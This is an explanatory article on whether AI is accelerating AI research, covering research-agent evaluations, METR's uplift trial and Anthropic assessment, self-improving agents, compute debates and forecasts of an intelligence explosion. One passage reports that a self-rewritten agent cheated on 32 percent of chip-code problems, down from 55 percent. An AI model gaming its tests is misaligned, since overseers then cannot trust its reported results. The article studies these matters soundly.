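Much of research consists of decisions that no program can score, such as which hypothesis to test or when to give up on an approach. The best-known attempt to automate the whole process is the AI Scientist, a pipeline that Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026. It generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers, one of which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

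Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, put that success in context. Three of the system's papers went to reviewers who did not know who had written them. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Peer review at AI conferences is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the largest, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. The AI Scientist showed that software can carry a small project from idea to finished paper, but one passing score at a workshop is little evidence of quality.

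Kirgis and colleagues proposed a stricter test called a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent could not look up the answer because their findings were not yet public.

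Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents failed at deciding what to do. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected their drafts in all of about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

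That AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If it can reliably recognize good research, developers could use its judgments to train better research agents, which would supply the missing signal that Salvaggio describes. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it can recognize good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

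Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. The newer evidence on judgment is mixed. In the November tests, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. But Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing among existing ideas may be easier than noticing, several days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

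It is also unclear how much this weakness would slow an AI company. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If it is mostly improving scores, agents like those in *PostTrainBench* could already take over much of it.

### Programmers with and without AI

An agent that fails as an independent researcher may still make a human researcher faster. The best-known experiment on this question, a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

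METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but the study's design can no longer reliably measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. The study therefore missed the work on which AI would have helped most, so its raw figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measures how much they get done.

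The slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a useful warning. They took about one and a half times as long as they thought they had. If Anthropic's engineers overrated Claude by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain in productivity would be about 2.7-fold. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, each point on the capability index would then add about 6 percent to research productivity instead of 9, while a self-sustaining loop requires 15 percent. Nobody has measured the error for today's tools, and it could be smaller, or users could even be underrating them, but a controlled experiment is still much better evidence than a survey of the people using the product.

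Automatic tests can also mislead. Whitfill and colleagues at METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-Bench's tests, which is the source of Reed's figure. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, a naive reading of the scores may overstate how useful agents are when they get no further guidance or feedback. Somebody therefore has to spend time reviewing an agent's work, but a rejected change isn't necessarily worthless, since it can be revised, as a human programmer's would be.

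### Agents that build agents

The tests so far cover single steps of research or people's productivity. None covers the whole process of one AI system developing its successor.

One part of AI research is building agents, the software that lets a model carry out tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compared an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with two people on each of its agent-building tasks. The people had about four hours and could use the same Claude model as an assistant, so the comparison measures roughly what a person still adds to the model. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three it did no better than either. Its scores were also averaged over three successful attempts, ignoring failed ones, which favored the agent. With only two people per task, the size of the human advantage is uncertain.

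Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, came closer to testing the loop in which AI improves AI research agents. Their company, Weco AI, makes a research agent that improves programs by trial and error. They used it to rewrite the code of a simpler research agent. After each rewrite, the new version worked on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system kept the change only if the results improved on data that the agent had not seen. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's own agent, which people had spent two years developing.

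The gains carried over to tasks outside the original set. The final version matched or beat Weco's agent on four other benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting. In a test of writing fast chip code, it cheated on 32 percent of the problems, down from 55 percent for the original version. These results make it unlikely that the system had merely learned to exploit its own scoring.

About three fifths of the rise in the score only brought the simple agent up to the level Weco's engineers had already reached. The first two improvements came within six attempts, and the other five took 79 more. Improvements may have become harder to find, although chance could produce the same pattern in a single run. Of two further runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

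The improved agents also did none of the improving in the eight-day run, because Weco's human-built agent wrote every revision. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the version from the 47th step did the rewriting in three new runs and Weco's agent did it in three others. All six runs started from the same code. If the improved version had been clearly better at making improvements, that would have been direct evidence of a loop that can speed itself up.

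The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The improved agent reached that level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it worked twice as fast, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. The underlying language models stayed the same, so even a clear win would have improved only the software around a model, and a company would still have had to spend months training a better model.

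## Measurements of acceleration inside and outside AI companies

Few laboratories can afford to repeat the full cycle of using AI to build better AI often enough to see whether it speeds up. AI companies repeat it with every model they build, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of the work AI now does.

### Shares of code and shares of work

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code before it previewed its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80 percent. Code per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

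An 80 percent share is compatible with almost any gain in output. The company could be producing the same amount of code as before, with Claude writing four fifths of it, or five times as much, if engineers write as much as ever and Claude adds four times that amount. The share also stops being informative as it nears 100 percent, even though AI may still be getting more useful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

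The volume of code is more informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used it to estimate uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition. Uplift is fourfold if AI is worth as much to the company as having technical staff who, without any AI, did all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

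Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Under a standard production function, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is then √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate barely changes if extra code is of little use without extra thinking. In that case, researchers would spend the time they saved on other work, so they would merge eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. That speedup would make them 2.75 times as productive.

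This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's result to about 2. Staff at METR also produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

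Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure, a median of 4, in a March 2026 survey. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions in an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of work that Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months. This is closer to what the loop requires than a count of lines of code, but it doesn't measure how much faster work gets done. If that 26 percent took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff would get about 1.35 times as much done. Most of a larger uplift would have to come from the work that people still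 supervise closely.

The trend in this measure matters more than its level. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first quarter of the work was. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt that, because the agents did the engineering well but abandoned good ideas too early.

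OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in the same month. Cunningham and colleagues cite a hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal AI coding. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. The figure measures how much computing power the company uses for AI labor, whereas the strength of the loop depends on research output.

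### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the output itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR is funded by donations and accepted no payment for the work. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

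According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two to three full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released.

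METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since then, and compared the slopes. The second is 1.9 times as steep. On this index, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as in the two years before. The result depends considerably on how one analyzes the scores:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
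|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of data and method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean that part of the doubling never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

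The index has recently risen about 29 points a year, roughly twice the earlier pace of about 15. If each point takes about 15 percent more compute or efficiency than the last, as on Epoch's scale, the yearly gain in the two combined rose from about eightfold to almost sixtyfold.

Another dispute is whether AI progress jumped once or has continued at a faster pace. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a family of models above its Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models rule that explanation out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that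 it matched the data quite well. A jump can come from one especially successful or large model, so only the change in slope would be evidence of a continuing speed-up.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

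Most of the evidence behind the 80 percent is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the ground that it could help competitors. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are the most important inputs to models of an intelligence explosion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

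Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could cause it to lose access to companies in future. But METR's staff had no obvious wish to find a large effect, since, according to Mowshowitz, they had not expected one. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result also roughly matches Anthropic's private estimate, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) puts just below two.

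A more serious limit is that METR's estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation, so future gains may hardly show up in the scores. METR has the same problem with its own tests, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

### From a twofold pace to a tenfold uplift

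If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates a speedup of about ten times for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps.

**Software is only part of progress.** Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If larger training runs used to supply half of the growth in capability, and they keep growing at the same rate, software progress has to be three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If larger runs used to supply a third, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

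Software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' labor. If the two matter equally and AI increases only the labor, the labor uplift has to be the square of the gain in software progress, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times.

**Faster research uses up easy ideas faster.** After months of rapid progress at Anthropic, each new idea takes more work than it did at the start. Sustaining the doubled pace therefore requires a larger uplift than reaching it did. Cotra estimates the required uplift at about 10.

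Cotra compares this uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Giving every researcher nine assistants would not be equivalent, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one researcher does. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff estimate the uplift from internal models at about 12, close to Cotra's result.

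Kwa's estimate from the volume of code is harder to reconcile with a twofold acceleration. By Cotra's own steps, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Uplift may have grown a lot between the second quarter, which Kwa's figures cover, and October, or AI may help with much more than coding. If neither is true, something besides AI labor contributed to the acceleration, or the acceleration was less than twofold.

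In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) proposes research compute, the computing power for experiments, as a possible cause, and points out that METR ruled out training compute but not research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give those researchers more chips. One of the researchers METR interviewed named ideas and compute as the only remaining bottlenecks.

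Tadepalli combines the two inputs as labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If the company increases research compute by the same factor as AI increases labor, AI labor deserves 55 percent of the credit for their joint effect and compute 45 percent. Applied to METR's 80 percent, the split is:

- AI labor: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44 percent
- research compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36 percent
- other causes: 20 percent

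This reply changes Cotra's second step. If compute grows along with labor, the speed of software progress rises in direct proportion to the uplift, and no squaring is needed. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then requires an uplift of only 2 to 3, and Kwa's 2.5 falls within that range.

Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it. The calculation assumes that additional compute costs the same however much Anthropic buys, which is probably false, since chips are scarce and the company also needs them to serve customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute and AI labor would deserve more of the credit. But by Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubles. Anthropic might also have been slow to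 move its chips to research. For METR's figure to hold, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since how to allocate compute is the company's most important regular decision.

Public spending data cannot settle whether growth in compute explains an acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by You, reports fourfold annual growth, but steady growth would explain only a steady pace. To explain an acceleration, research compute would have to have grown faster than it used to. The spending total also includes chips that serve customers. Anthropic's September measurements cover how it allocates compute, so the company has at least some of the data needed to test Tadepalli's argument. During METR's visit, the company dropped a planned check of how it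 divides compute between capabilities and safety.

How much of the acceleration to credit to AI also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the whole acceleration. But only the direct effect counts for a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. In Tadepalli's formula, a twofold uplift doubles the pace of software progress if research compute also doubles, but raises it by a factor of only about 1.5 if compute stays the same.

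### Trends that outsiders can check

Public benchmark scores had shown an acceleration before METR's visit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores from earlier ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. It had not sped up on the fourth, which was built from unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on those problems, and developers have not trained them for these conditions.

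The candidates included a hyperbola, which rises to infinity in a finite time. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data do not exclude compounding growth. But the simplest reading is that a new training method raised the pace once, around 2024, when AI did far less of the research than it does now. AI progress can therefore double in speed without a feedback loop. METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 also includes this change, so part of what METR measures may be the arrival of reasoning models at Anthropic.

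A trend that combines several companies can accelerate even if no single company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

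METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined how fast people and AI systems together add to public knowledge, whereas benchmarks measure what models can do under test conditions. METR collected long-running records of discoveries and checked whether their slopes had changed around January 2026.

Computer security changed most sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. For cURL, a common tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. At least part of the increase comes from minor flaws, since 12 of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities that reports link to AI are rated low severity. In the first half of 2026, newly recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent. Those that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10 percent, though attacks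 often come months after disclosure.

Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. METR considers the three solutions only weak evidence of an acceleration.

The third group of records is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because it concerns more efficient algorithms. METR followed seven of these records and found no clear acceleration in any. One comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants and earlier researchers cut the training time about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small part of that reduction. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that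 rate.

One of the seven, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since broken its trend. It describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known value by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. In the autumn of 2026, an AI system at OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. The exponent concerns arbitrarily large tables, so the proof does not by itself make AI training cheaper, but it weakens any argument that AI cannot make major discoveries about algorithms.

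The public record could also be missing progress inside the companies, which have good reason to keep efficient training methods secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier language models, so outside contestants may not have the tools that its own researchers use. Some of the gains the companies have disclosed are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important operation in training the Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with work that improved the efficiency of its models' text generation by more than 15 percent.

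A December 2026 statement from Anthropic supports the view that much of the progress is hidden. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute. This agrees with METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also lowers Cotra's estimate. If larger training runs contributed little to past progress, software progress has to be only slightly more than twice as fast to double the overall rate, and Cotra's second step then gives an uplift of about 4.

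Kaplan's statement does not specify what the algorithmic progress consisted of. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better data or from a few innovations that help mainly in large training runs. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, a premise that Tadepalli's argument requires.

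### What the next readings would have to show

A doubling of the pace of progress could be the start of a compounding loop, but a lasting one-time improvement in research tools would look the same at first. If every researcher became ten times as productive and stayed at that level, progress would speed up at once, then slow toward its old rate as the easy ideas ran out.

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use show how much AI has to improve just to prevent that. They use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At twice the usual pace, the gain becomes ninefold, which in the long run requires research effort to grow ninefold a year too. If hiring and new chips still supply a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows by more than threefold a year.

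In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better models provide more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The report changed Davidson's view of the first link most, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large rise in labor. The second link also looks stronger, since labor has apparently doubled the pace without a shortage of compute. Davidson still thinks a shortage could appear later, and concludes that the evidence "could go either way".

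The conclusion about the second link depends on Davidson's premise that labor growth has sped up and compute growth has not. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, the doubling is weak evidence of what labor can do without the extra chips.

Staff reports allow a check on the first link. Staff estimated uplift at about 4 in March and about 12 in early November, a threefold rise. At 29 points a year, the index would have gained about 18 points in that time, so uplift rose 6 or 7 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at about 15 percent per point, or 7 percent if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Even with these generous reports, the rise is therefore below the higher threshold and close to the lower one. The comparison is only rough because the reports are informal and staff may not have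 been answering the same question.

The index itself will take time to separate the possibilities. The table starts from the present rate of 29 points a year.

| What happens to the pace over the next year | Points gained after six months | Points gained after a year |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles again | 17 | 42 |
| It stays the same | 15 | 29 |
| It falls by half, to about the old rate | 12 | 21 |

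After six months the three paths are only two or three points apart, which is hard to detect when two versions of the same Anthropic model can differ by more than one and a half points. After a year the differences are large enough to see, if the benchmarks still have room for higher scores.

Even 42 points would not establish a self-sustaining acceleration if research compute had grown unusually fast in the same year. Anthropic would have to report how much compute its experiments used so that others could subtract the effect. Similar gains on research tasks without an answer key would show that the speed-up extends beyond what programs can grade. Similar gains at other developers would make it less likely that the result came from an error in Anthropic's earlier scores. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations lasting access to its internal data, which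 would let them repeat METR's measurement with the same methods.

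## Surveys of researchers and the record of past forecasts

Evaluators will need about another year of readings to tell a compounding loop from a one-time jump. Until then, forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend partly on judgment. Several research groups have asked informed people for their judgments, and the answers range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Comparing older forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how much weight such judgments deserve.

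### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company and nine were at universities. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" This wording sets no time scale, so someone who expected the process to take twenty years and someone who expected it to take two months could both say yes.

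Of the 25 participants, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and 11 discussed compute as a limit. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Later experiments by Kirgis and colleagues supported that expectation.

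Most company researchers thought that steadily improving current methods would lead to automated AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Among the exceptions, one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and visible.

The participants offered several explanations for this divide. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections to AI progress failed, and that their leaders encouraged talk about self-improvement. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies relying on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The interviews cannot show which explanation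 matters most.

The sample is also unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or related subjects, and about one in seven took part. Researchers who consider the idea a waste of time were probably less likely to accept.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found that 91 percent of responding Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

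Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed about what AI will be able to do, but they reasoned similarly about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff know more about Anthropic's models than the public does, but they also chose to work there and benefit if the company succeeds.

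PyTorchKR reports that the researchers also fed the answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median staff member's answers implied that the US economy would grow 17.1 percent in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4 percent. Even 5.4 percent is about twice the normal rate, so some of the predicted boom may come from the model's assumptions.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers to an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful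 non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens. The median expert's answers were 80 percent and 2050, and the median superforecaster's were 80 percent and 2047. The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. When that chance is included, the experts' figures imply even odds of AGI only in the late 2050s.

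These dates concern AI's abilities across the economy, which could arrive with or without an intelligence explosion. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) addressed an explosion more directly. In this pilot study, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both larger training budgets and better algorithms by measuring how much more computing power developers would have needed to build a newer model with older methods.

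The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. The question includes the effects of extra spending on chips as well as better software, so a "yes" would not prove that AI had caused the acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled uses a different measure and a later starting point, and it covers one company for about a year.

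The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The groups still disagreed when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects. The medians could have shifted considerably with a few different participants, because there were only 18 and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

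### What became of the early dates

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built in the twentieth century, and none was. This counts against his judgment of how fast people would build AI, but it doesn't test his feedback loop, which was supposed to begin only once the machine existed.

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves another four years. AI now surpasses nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but not at choosing research problems, so it does not yet meet his description.

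Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in about 2045, and neither date has arrived. If machines reach the human level in 2029, he will have been right about a capability, but whether he was right about the singularity will still be unknown.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern benchmarks and revenue. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low on several measures.

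The table gives some of the forecasts Todd collected and one from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about AI's effect on its own development.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
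| Experts on the institute's panel, late 2025 | 33 percent on a very hard programming test by the end of 2030 | 33 percent soon after the survey closed |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

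The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because the hard test had only 15 problems, of which the new model solved five. Mathematics gives much stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

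Forecasters underestimated some AI capabilities but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast in another survey was 40 percent for FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7, but 20 points too low for a computer-security test. Forecasters were more accurate about how quickly AI would change the economy, as Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

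The many underestimates are also not independent. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the new pace would last, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on several benchmarks at once, for the same reason. Todd also misread the scales at first. When progress is steady, a test score that rises from 2 to 4 percent may later rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

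Expert forecasts can also fall behind while a survey is still running. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

### From "AI 2027" to November 2026

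The best-known dated forecast of an intelligence explosion is "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The title misled many readers about the forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had already slipped to 2028. Other members had later medians.

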